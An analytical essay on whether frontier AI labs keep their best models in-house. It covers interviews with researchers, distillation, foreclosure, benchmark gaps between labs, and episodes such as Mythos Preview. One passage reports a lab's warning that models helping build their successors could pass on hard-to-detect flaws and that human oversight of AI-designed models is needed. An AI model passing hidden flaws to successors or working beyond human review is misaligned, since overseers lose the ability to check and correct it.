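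Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected such limits. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often thought ideas would be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can easily produce many of both. Eleven named computing power as a possible limit. If AI systems doing the research must wait for the same chips as the human team did, writing code faster mostly means that more experiments are waiting to run.

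Anthropic's own account from the autumn does not describe a sustained speed-up either. In an amended prospectus, it told investors that none of its current models had crossed its threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It was still evaluating the data and thought future models might soon cross the threshold. A Romanian news report on the same filing, *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, dates it to November 2 and adds Anthropic's admission that it had failed in the past to identify significant accelerations in its development before they happened, and may fail again.

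The admission means there have been accelerations, at least for a while. But five months after Favaro and Clark published their figures, Anthropic, which had given so much of its coding to AI, could not yet point to a lasting change of pace. Its public models didn't pull ahead of its competitors' either. Mowshowitz attributes part of its weaker third quarter to a period when its models compared less well in practice with those of OpenAI and others. This shows only that in-house use hadn't given Anthropic a visible lead, not that it achieves little, since OpenAI presumably uses its own models for research too.

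A lab also gains less by withholding its model if its competitors have models of their own. Suppose a lab's new model makes its research a third faster, so in one year the lab does 16 months' worth of work at the old pace. If its competitors have no AI help, withholding the model puts the lab four months ahead. If their own models already make them a quarter faster, they do 15 months' worth, and the lead is only one month. The gap could widen if faster research produces models that speed up research even more. One of the researchers feared this kind of race, in which the first lab to automate AI research permanently controls the direction of AI.

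Safety checks slow this down, if labs do them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors that models which help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too fast for the company to evaluate them. Anthropic also doesn't expect that it can safely let Claude design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. If Anthropic keeps that oversight, its staff will still have to read and understand the work, and they won't be able to read eight times faster.

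### What a release gives away

Selling access to a model lets competitors learn from it. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains a cheaper model to reproduce its answers. The copy usually doesn't match the original, but the copier skips much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. The original developer can forbid distillation and watch for suspicious customers, though a careful copier can spread its questions over many accounts.

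A PhD student told Field and colleagues that labs would probably train a large base model and never release it, partly because serving it would be uneconomical and partly because competitors could distill it. The labs would instead distill it themselves into cheaper models and sell those. A lab that does this controls how much of the original's ability goes into the models it sells, and competitors can copy only those weaker models.

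Whether a lab gains by withholding its best model depends on how soon competitors would catch up anyway. Suppose a lab earns an extra $200 million a month from its full model, or $120 million from a weaker version, until competitors match it. If they need eight months on their own but only four when they can copy the full model, releasing it brings in $800 million and releasing the weaker version brings in $960 million, so the lab does better by withholding the full model. If they would need only five months on their own, the weaker version brings in $600 million and the full model still brings in $800 million, so the lab does better by releasing the full model even though others will copy it. Fear of copying therefore gives a lab more reason to withhold its best model when it is far ahead than when the race is close.

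Competitors can learn some things without a release. Three of the interviewed researchers doubted that labs could protect an advantage even by keeping a model in-house, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other labs make the same discoveries independently. A lab that announces an impressive result without releasing the model also shows competitors that the result is possible, so they don't have to wonder whether to try.

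### Selling products and keeping the model

The journalist Alex Kantrowitz argued in July 2026, in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, that labs might do better to stop selling their best models and sell only the products they build with them. He thought there might soon be five, six or seven labs at the frontier, because Chinese open-weight developers were catching up and Google, Meta and SpaceX were investing without much regard for profit. Competition on that scale lowers the price of access to a model. Most of the profit would then go to companies with the best products and those that own the computing power to run them.

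He thinks a lab's best strategy depends on the size of its lead. One or two labs that are far ahead should sell access at a high markup, while several labs that are essentially tied should sell products. A lab with a narrow lead, as he thought OpenAI and Anthropic had, may do best to "pull up the ladder" by keeping its newest model for itself and using it to build software that competitors can't build with the previous generation. He argues that many established software companies would be easy to beat as long as they can't buy the same model, because they are slow and tied to old products.

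Close competition can give a lab a reason to keep a model in-house, which is almost the reverse of the economic theory in which a close race pushes labs to sell. Much of the difference comes from the price of API access. A lab that earns a large margin on access gives up a lot by refusing to sell. If competitors have already pushed that margin close to zero, the lab gives up little, and denying the model to other software companies may be worth more than selling it.

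The argument holds only if the better product keeps its advantage after competitors match the model. Suppose a lab is four months ahead and keeps its model to itself for that time, giving up $300 million a month in API profit, or $1.2 billion in total. If the better product adds $100 million a month in profit, the lab needs a year to break even. For the last eight months of that year, other companies will have access to an equally good model and can copy the product. The lab comes out ahead only if its customers stay, perhaps because they have stored their work in the product or trained their staff on it. The API customers it turned away may not come back, since a competitor will have been serving them for four months.

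Labs also don't know most industries well, and a frontier lab researcher in the interview study thought this gave them "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world. Coding tools are an exception because the lab's own engineers use them. Kantrowitz's argument is most convincing for coding and weaker for fields like hospital administration.

Kantrowitz concedes that the plan would probably demolish the labs' API revenue just as they prepare to sell shares, and calls the scenario unlikely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea in an interview that week. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, calling concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing". He stated his intent clearly, but his statement doesn't commit OpenAI to anything and is compatible with a milder version of the plan. A lab could offer its best model only inside its own chat assistant and coding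 tool, which would let millions of people use it but prevent other companies from building products on it.

Some labs have already refused to supply companies that compete with them. Economists call this foreclosure, which is when a supplier denies its rivals an input they need or gives them worse access to it. In August 2026, OpenAI told the code editor Cursor that its access to OpenAI's models would end on November 12. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz presents this as part of a broader change in which labs choose partners, cut off rivals and ration their strongest models.

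But Cursor's case is weak evidence for the products-only strategy. OpenAI acted after Cursor had been bought by SpaceX, which runs its own frontier lab. OpenAI cited its experience of Elon Musk's companies breaking contracts. Before the purchase, Cursor had competed with OpenAI's coding tool for some time without losing access. OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic, which also sells a competing coding tool, increased Cursor's allocation of Claude the same day OpenAI acted, as the theory of competing suppliers predicts.

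A lab would rarely cut off a product maker just to win its users. Suppose the lab earns $10 a month for each user who reaches its model through another company's code editor, and $30 for each user of its own coding tool. Cutting off the editor pays only if more than a third of those users switch to the lab's tool. If the editor can offer them an equally good model from another lab, very few will. More would be likely to switch if no other lab had a comparable model, so cutting off product makers is most likely to work with the kind of model a lab would most want to keep to itself.

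The other restrictions on Tunguz's list have different causes. Anthropic limits its strongest model, Mythos 5, to approved partners in Project Glasswing. OpenAI first offered versions of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government asked it to. Anthropic's Fable model was unavailable outside the United States for three weeks after a government export order. None of these cases is evidence that a lab held back a model to protect its own products, although those products may benefit from a restriction adopted for other reasons.

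### A finished model held in reserve

A lab might also keep a finished model unreleased so it can respond to a newcomer. Suppose an entrant would have to spend 300 to build a model slightly better than the one the lab sells. If the lab keeps selling its old model, the entrant will earn 500. If the lab releases its finished model the same day, and that model is better than the entrant's, the entrant will earn only 100 and lose money. An entrant that expects the lab to release the better model will stay out.

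The threat to release a new model deters entrants only if the lab would carry it out. Suppose that without an entrant, the lab would earn 600 from its old model, or 550 from the new one after paying for the release, so it has no reason to launch. If a rival entered, the old model would earn 250 and the new one 300, so the lab would launch. The entrant can work this out in advance, and if it stays out as a result, the lab keeps earning 600 without releasing the new model.

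To be deterred, the entrant also has to believe that the hidden model exists. With these figures, it enters if it thinks the chance of a hidden model is below one half. A lab with this strategy would therefore want to show what its unreleased system can do, and publishing the system's results is a good way to do that. Labs also publish such results to attract staff and investors, or because they are proud of them, so an announcement alone is weak evidence of motive.

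Deterrence probably explains little about how the frontier labs behave toward each other. Each already has a research team, a great many chips and a model nearly as good as the others', so holding a model in reserve comes too late to keep any of them out. Companies with large profits elsewhere may enter even when they expect to lose money for years. A lab that holds back a model to discourage newcomers also bears the whole cost, while its established competitors share the benefit. The lab also has to keep replacing the model as others improve theirs.

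### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues asked researchers whether labs would release models of this kind. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 of the 182 people they had invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics, from PhD students to professors. The other five were two researchers at large technology companies, a startup founder and two people at nonprofits. Field and colleagues found seven of the 25 through published papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants.

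The main question on this subject was whether organizations would deploy AI systems that could significantly accelerate AI research, keep them internal, use them to make money or use them for research. The first author read the transcripts and grouped the reasons people gave. To classify each person's overall view, the team gave Claude the anonymized transcripts one at a time. Claude marked each person as expecting internal use, expecting public release, giving an uncertain or conditional answer, or taking no clear position.

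Of the twenty people whose answers were clear enough to classify, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six had more complicated views. Three of those six thought it would vary by company. The paper's example is Meta's openness compared with OpenAI's more closed approach, but this is already out of date because Meta's main 2026 model is not open.

The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure: 17 of the 25 expected AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments. The two results don't match even if all six complicated answers count as expecting internal use. The abstract's broader wording may explain some of the difference. The figure of ten out of twenty is safer because the paper states the question and how it classified the answers.

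The researchers gave these reasons, and many gave more than one:

| Reasons to keep the model internal | Transcripts | Reasons to release it | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing it would help competitors | 12 | The lab needs revenue and investment | 10 |
| Computing power is limited | 10 | Governments would intervene | 7 |
| Others might copy or misuse it | 6 | The lab's business model or culture favors openness | 6 |
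| | | Outside customers have expertise the lab lacks | 4 |
| | | Secrets get out anyway | 3 |

These counts show how often people mentioned a reason, not how many it convinced. Ten people mentioned financial pressure but only four expected public release, so at least six of those ten did not expect it. Some saw the pressure but thought other motives would outweigh it. Some of the reasons given for release also wouldn't lead to public access. One frontier lab researcher predicted that the FBI would raid a lab that kept such a model to itself, but a raid would give the model to the government. Leaks and parallel discoveries would help other labs catch up, which would shorten the leader's advantage without giving customers access.

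The sample is small and far from random. Only 14% of those invited took part, and people who agree to an hour's conversation about AI automating AI research probably take the idea more seriously than those who decline. Finding participants by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" would have had a similar effect. Some contacts came from a training program in AI safety, a field whose members worry about secret AI development more than most. The first author grouped the reasons alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have grouped them the same way, and one of the frontier labs makes the model that classified the answers. Field and colleagues don't claim a consensus among AI researchers. The interviews are a good source for the considerations involved, including some that people inside the labs find persuasive. But they don't show how a lab's executives will weigh those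 considerations, and by late 2026 the answers were more than a year old.

### The need for revenue

The startup founder in the study thought people overrate the chance of labs keeping models secret. The founder argued that holding a model back is expensive and that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year", which means showing investors that revenue is growing.

Anthropic's prospectus gives some evidence that a lab would lose sales by keeping new models in-house. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. But that figure overstates what Anthropic would lose by delaying a release, because many of those customers would have gone on paying for an older Claude model, at least until a competitor offered something better. Spending has also risen so fast that most of it was bound to go to recent models.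 Customers who together spent $100 a year earlier were spending about $900 by September 2026.

Customers probably wouldn't wait very long. Many have no long-term contract and can reduce their spending at any time, as Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) point out in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing even one would hurt. Anthropic expects payment by use to remain the "substantial majority" of its revenue for the foreseeable future, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Customers who pay that way can leave by sending their next request to another lab. But a lab can also charge by use for its own products, so payment by use isn't quite the same as API revenue, and its share of revenue can't show how much Anthropic would lose under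 Kantrowitz's plan.

Anthropic could easily afford to keep one model in-house for several months while it went on selling the others, but it couldn't afford to stop selling altogether. Muppidi and Hirsch put its cash and readily accessible investments at about $132 billion at the end of June, and its operating loss for the first half of the year was only $693 million. However, Mowshowitz relays a Wall Street Journal estimate that Anthropic has around $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. That is between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, so its cash and investments would cover two to three years of those bills if it spent them on nothing else.

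Investors can't order a lab to release a model if they don't control it. At Anthropic, a company organized by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a separate trust can elect most of the board, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But investors can refuse to buy more shares, or offer less for them. In late October some of them valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from about $2 trillion before it disclosed some of its finances at an investor event, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Quarterly growth had slowed from 145% to 45%. Stock markets around the world were also falling, so the slowdown may explain only part of the drop, but a lab planning to sell shares would hardly want to slow its growth further by keeping its newest model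 off the market.

Google and Meta have advertising income, so they are under less of this pressure. Some of the interviewed researchers thought that labs inside larger companies had more freedom to keep models internal than companies that depend on API revenue. The financial argument for release is therefore strongest for OpenAI and Anthropic, and it weakens for them too if their own products start to earn more than access to their models.

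Even a lab that badly needs revenue can earn it by selling a model weaker than its best. Some of the researchers expected labs to sell distilled or restricted versions while keeping their most advanced systems in-house. How capable those versions must be depends on how good competitors' models are, so a lab that is further ahead can hold back more.

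## How far ahead the leading lab is, and what public scores leave out

Outsiders can mostly judge a lab's lead only by comparing the models that labs have released. Several organizations do this by giving those models the same tests.

### Gaps between released models

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A combined score is useful over several years, whereas a single test stops separating the best models once they all get nearly everything right. Epoch AI estimates how hard each test is by comparing models that took several of the tests, so good results on hard tests raise a score more. A model needs at least four test results to get a score. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison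 with others. A five-point gain should be about the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models had taken the top place by June 2026, but none held it for 100 days, and the median stay was about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. In the scores and release dates that Epoch AI compiled in September 2026, the lead passed from one company to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026. In the other eight cases, a company overtook its own model.

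Competitors overtake any one model quickly, but a company can lead for much longer by releasing new models often. OpenAI led from September 12, 2024 to June 9, 2026, almost 21 months, except for two periods of about three weeks each when Google led. Anthropic then took the lead with Claude Fable 5.

Some of these leads are too small to mean much. Fable 5 displaced GPT-5.5 Pro with a score of 162.5 to 161.7, and the 90% confidence intervals for both run from about 159 to 165. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change at the top, and it recalculates every score as it adds tests and models. In its July edition, GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead, by 161.3 to 161.0.

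The distance to the rest of the field is easier to see in the table, which gives Epoch AI's score for each developer's best released model in mid-August 2026. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents about 26 days of progress.

| Developer | Best released model | Score (90% interval) | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | – | – |
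| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 (153.5–157.2) | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 7.3 | 6.3 |

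OpenAI and Anthropic were level, and everyone else was four to six months behind. Google's score may reflect what it chose to release more than what it could build, because Flash is its line of smaller models.

In September, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. That is a lead of less than two months. Astra did best in mathematics, but on software engineering tests alone it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A lab can therefore be behind overall while leading in the skill its own researchers use most. The software engineering ranking also depends on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) found Astra ahead of Fable 5.1, by 59% to 52%, on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line.

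Hacking ability is a useful check on these averages because governments test it themselves. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives models narrow hacking tasks and "cyber ranges", simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Two such jumps in the same month suggest that neither lab had a long lead. But April is when outsiders saw these abilities, and either lab could have had them for some time before.

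### How far open-weight models trail

A closed lab no longer has an ability to itself once an open-weight model matches it. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and counted back to the most recent date when the best closed model wasn't clearly better. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

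Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months depends on a lenient definition of catching up. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months. The average gap between the best closed and open-weight models was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so it takes nearly seven months to move 8 points.

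Estimates for particular skills are mostly longer than four months:

| Who measured it | What they tested | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months (6 on the stricter definition) |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |

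The September and October figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as a closed model from February on narrow hacking tasks, but only as well as one from the previous November on long simulated attacks. AISI had earlier estimated the gap at 6 to 10 months, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. The October estimate covers a newer model and different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. CAISI, the American government's center for testing AI models, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

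A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, which a closed model had first reached only 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed models had improved a lot in those 3.4 months. Claude Fable 5, released a week before GLM-5.2, scored 60, a gap of nine points compared with the five that Taboga reports.

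These estimates may all be too low. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores. However, Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to publish with open weights, was only about five points behind the leader in July. Epoch AI separately found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

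### How holding times distort the gap

All these comparisons start from the day a model became available. If two labs keep their models for different lengths of time before releasing them, the public gap between the labs differs from the real one.

Suppose Lab A finishes a model and Lab B later finishes an equally good one. The true gap is the time between those two dates. Each lab releases its model after its own holding time. The public gap is the time between the two releases, so:

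public gap = true gap + (follower's holding time − leader's holding time)

If Lab A finishes its model on January 1 and holds it for five months, outsiders get it on June 1. If Lab B finishes an equal model on April 1 and holds it for one month, outsiders get it on May 1. Lab A is three months ahead, but its public lead is 3 + (1 − 5) = −1 months, so Lab B appears to be one month ahead.

The public gap between two labs differs from the true gap only by the difference in how long each lab holds its models before release. If both hold them for six months, the public gap is accurate, although the public is six months behind both labs. If each lab might hold its models for anywhere from one to five months, a public lead of one month could be anything from a true lead of five months to a true deficit of three.

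This means the scores are more reliable for comparing some pairs of labs than others. In August, OpenAI appeared to be about three weeks behind Anthropic, so it would have been ahead if it had held its model a month longer than Anthropic before release. Meta appeared to be about six months behind. It could have been level with Anthropic only if it had held its model six months longer than Anthropic held Fable 5, or had a much better model that it hadn't released.

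The open-weight lag needs the same correction. If closed labs held their models for four months before release and open-weight developers held theirs for one, a public lag of four months would be a true lag of seven. But nobody has measured whether closed labs hold their models longer.

The formula also assumes that each lab eventually releases the model it finished. If a lab releases a weaker version, the index scores only that version and misses about 26 days of progress for each point of difference. If the lab never releases the model, the index has nothing to measure. Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview and Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician", which it marks as unreleased, but gives neither a score.

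Public scores from April 2026 may have overstated OpenAI's lead over Anthropic. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, Anthropic's best model with a score was Claude Opus 4.7, almost six points lower, a gap of about five months at the usual rate of progress. But Anthropic already had Mythos Preview, and less than seven weeks later it released Fable 5, which scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 Pro. Labs sometimes improve in jumps, so Anthropic could have made all of that progress after April 23, but it seems more likely that much of the improvement already existed in April and the index couldn't measure it.

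### What is known about holding times

Labs rarely publish the date they finished a model. That date is also hard to define, because a lab keeps adjusting a model for months after the main training run and may use several versions in-house during that time. Neither AI Frontiers nor the employees who spoke to Mills gave any measurements.

Labs occasionally announce a model well before selling it, and the gap gives a minimum for how long the lab kept the model to itself. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025, 117 days later. OpenAI must have had some version of o3 before the announcement, so it held the model for longer than that, unless the version it sold in April was different enough to count as a new model.

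This delay affected the rankings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead in March 2025 with a score of 144.6, and the April version of o3 scored 147.1. If OpenAI had sold an equally good version in December, Google would not have led that spring. At least one of the lead changes usually listed may therefore have come from OpenAI's timing.

But o3 may not be typical. Outsiders know how long OpenAI held it before release only because OpenAI chose to announce it early, and a lab that wants to hide a model won't announce it. Holding times may also have changed a lot since early 2025, as labs started to find their models more useful for their own research and more dangerous to release.

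The short intervals between releases don't show that labs hold models only briefly before release. A lab could release a new model every seven weeks and still hold each one for six months if it always had several in progress.

If labs suddenly began holding models longer, the index might show it, because the public frontier would rise more slowly for a while. Each extra month of holding would put the index about 1.2 points below the old trend. Epoch AI extended its trend line to early September 2026, where it reaches 165.3, and Astra scored 166, so there is no sign of a large slowdown. But the uncertainty range for that date starts at 162.0, so almost three extra months of holding could go undetected. Longer holding could also go undetected if labs were making faster progress internally, because the two effects could cancel out.

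If labs hold new systems for two to five months before release, and their internal systems improve at the same rate as the public frontier, a lab's best internal system would be roughly two to six points above its best public one. That range is a guess. If it is right, the gap would be about as large as many of the gaps between labs.

### What a few months are worth

Converting a hidden lead from months into ability helps show how much it matters. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes about half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every 4.3 months.

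If the time horizon doubles every D months, the model of a lab that is L months ahead can do tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. With a doubling time of four months, a three-month lead gives a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7. If the rival's model can do a task that takes a person ten hours, the leader's can do one that takes about seventeen.

The same lead is worth more when progress is faster:

| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
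|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |

In August 2025, AI Frontiers was still quoting a doubling time of about seven months, though the index was already rising faster. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, so a four-month lead equaled about 2.7 points before that date and about 5 points after it.

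By the same conversion, the 8-point gap between closed and open-weight models in early 2026 means the best closed models could do tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight ones could. That matters a lot to someone who needs the longer tasks done, but little or not at all if the tasks are short enough for both.

This arithmetic should be treated with caution, because a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful, and the link between the index and the time horizon dates from the index's launch. The lead still lasts only three months, and faster AI progress does little to speed up work that depends on customers or regulators. So faster progress makes a short lead more valuable mainly for work the lab can do on its own computers.

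### Whether leads compound

A lab with a better model can do research faster, which should give it the next model sooner. But if each lab's speed depends only on how good its own models are, the follower speeds up in the same way later, and the lead in months stays the same.

Suppose Lab A takes four months to double the length of tasks its models can do, then three months, then two, because each model helps to build the next. Lab B does exactly the same but starts three months later:

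| Date | Lab A's task length | Lab B's task length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| August 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| October 1 | 8 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

Lab B is always three months behind the leading lab, but the gap in ability between them keeps growing. That is enough to worry someone who thinks a decisive advantage depends on ability, even though Lab B still takes only three months to match any given model.

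Lab A's lead in months can grow only if it has some advantage that Lab B won't have when it reaches the same point. The most obvious one is money, because a better model brings in revenue that pays for more chips, which let the lab run more AI researchers and more experiments. Lab B might also lose investors or staff because it is behind. But a rich follower such as Google or Meta can outspend a leader that depends on its sales.

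Followers can also learn from leaks and from the leader's announced results, and they may be able to use the leader's model. Suppose a lab uses its sixth model to help build its seventh, uses the seventh to help build its eighth, and then sells the eighth. A competitor can use the eighth to help build its own next model without paying to develop the sixth and seventh. On this view, a lead in AI-driven research disappears each time the leader releases a model.

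That argument is right about the tool but incomplete. A customer of the eighth model can have it write code, plan experiments and interpret results, which is a large part of research. But the customer doesn't get the model's parameters or training method, and still needs chips and data to train a comparable model. The leader can also limit how much customers use the model, charge high prices, or forbid them to build competing models with it, although that ban is hard to enforce when the model is helping with ordinary programming.

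The argument also depends on how quickly the leader releases its models. A follower can use either its own best model or the best one the leader sells, so its research tools trail the leader's by the true gap between the labs or by the time the leader holds a model back, whichever is shorter. If the true gap is three months and the leader sells its model after one month, the follower's tools are one month behind. If the leader waits five months, they are at most three months behind, because the follower builds an equal model itself after three. The last two months of waiting slow that follower down very little, though they still keep the model from weaker labs that have nothing as good.

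A leading lab that wants its lead to compound therefore has a reason to withhold its model until its closest competitor is about to match it, but little reason to wait longer. It has to guess when that will be, because it can't see the competitor's internal progress.

So far the public record doesn't show that being ahead helps a lab get further ahead. GPT-4's lead of nearly a year was the longest, and it came before labs could use AI for much of their research. OpenAI was at the top for 21 months before Anthropic moved slightly ahead. The top score has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024, and GPT-6 Astra is close to that line. The lag of open-weight models grew from three months to four in one set of estimates and shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 in another.

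Public scores can't show a lead that a lab keeps to itself. They are also a weak guide to what happens next, because labs have relied heavily on AI for research for only about a year. Leading labs may also slow themselves down. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't adopt similar ones.

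## What labs did when a rival released or held back a model

If a rival's launch forces a lab to sell its best model, we would expect the lab to release the model it was holding back, rather than a weaker one, soon after the launch. Eight episodes since 2022 give some idea of how often this happens.

### Google's chatbots and DeepSeek's R1

Google presented LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021, but for the next year and a half it let outsiders try only small demonstrations. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to people in the United States and Britain on March 21, 111 days after ChatGPT's release.

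Google's release of Bard after ChatGPT is the clearest case of a rival's launch leading a lab to release a kind of system it had long held back. Google's executives had said they were cautious because wrong answers would damage a company people trust for search results. Google also earned most of its money from advertisements beside those results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly would have taken some of that business. This disincentive, known as Arrow's replacement effect, weakened once ChatGPT could take the same searches. Even then, Google first ran Bard on a light version of LaMDA, although it had announced a much larger model, PaLM, in April 2022.

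Like Google, OpenAI had an unreleased model when a rival released one. It had announced o3 in December 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 with open weights on January 20, 2025. Taboga judges R1 about level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (pieces of words) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1-preview.

After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to "pull up some releases". On January 31 OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller version of o3. People could try it for free, and developers paid $4.40 per million output tokens. Two days later OpenAI launched a research tool that ran on a version of o3, for subscribers paying $200 a month. It also began to show users more of o3-mini's reasoning, as R1 had shown its own from the start.

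OpenAI had said in December, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January and o3 shortly afterward, so the timing of o3-mini doesn't show that OpenAI was responding quickly to R1. Developers couldn't buy access to o3 until April 16, 86 days after R1's release. Because R1 had matched a model OpenAI was already selling, OpenAI could respond by cutting prices and showing more of its models' reasoning while it held back o3, its best model.

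The closed labs may also have lost few customers to R1 at first. Taboga estimates that on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many labs' models, closed models from four leading American labs handled 64% of the traffic in the week R1 appeared and 62% a year later. Their share had dropped to 23% by July 2026, though their traffic had grown almost fortyfold since R1. OpenRouter's users can switch models unusually easily, so the labs' direct customers were probably even slower to leave. OpenAI eventually responded to DeepSeek's openness by publishing open-weight models in August 2025, but they were small and not its best.

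### Olympiad gold

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Altman said OpenAI wouldn't release anything with that level of mathematical ability for many months.

Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, for a version of Gemini Deep Think that the olympiad's own coordinators had graded. On August 1, it started selling its highest-paying subscribers a faster version, which reached only bronze level in Google's tests. It gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians. On August 7, OpenAI released GPT-5, but not its own gold-medal model.

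Each lab knew within days that its rival had an equally good system, and neither sold its own to the general public that summer. Both had ordinary reasons to wait. The models ran for hours on each problem, which is expensive, and OpenAI's was a research prototype. It is hard to say when the wait ended, because a lab can use a prototype's methods in later products without announcing it.

In November 2025, DeepSeek ended the two labs' exclusive hold on this ability by publishing the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which it said also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. Its model specialized in proofs, while OpenAI had described its own as a general reasoning model, so DeepSeek's may not have matched OpenAI's in other areas. Still, anyone with enough chips could run DeepSeek's model about four months after OpenAI's announcement.

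### Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, said the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" in software. Unlike earlier models, it could also write code to exploit them.

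Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and would offer it to only a few companies through an existing program. By April 16, OpenAI had released the model as GPT-5.4-Cyber. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to April 16, 2026* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's counter to Mythos. The dates only partly support this, because OpenAI had nearly finished the model when Anthropic made its announcement. At most, OpenAI was reacting to an earlier leak about Mythos.

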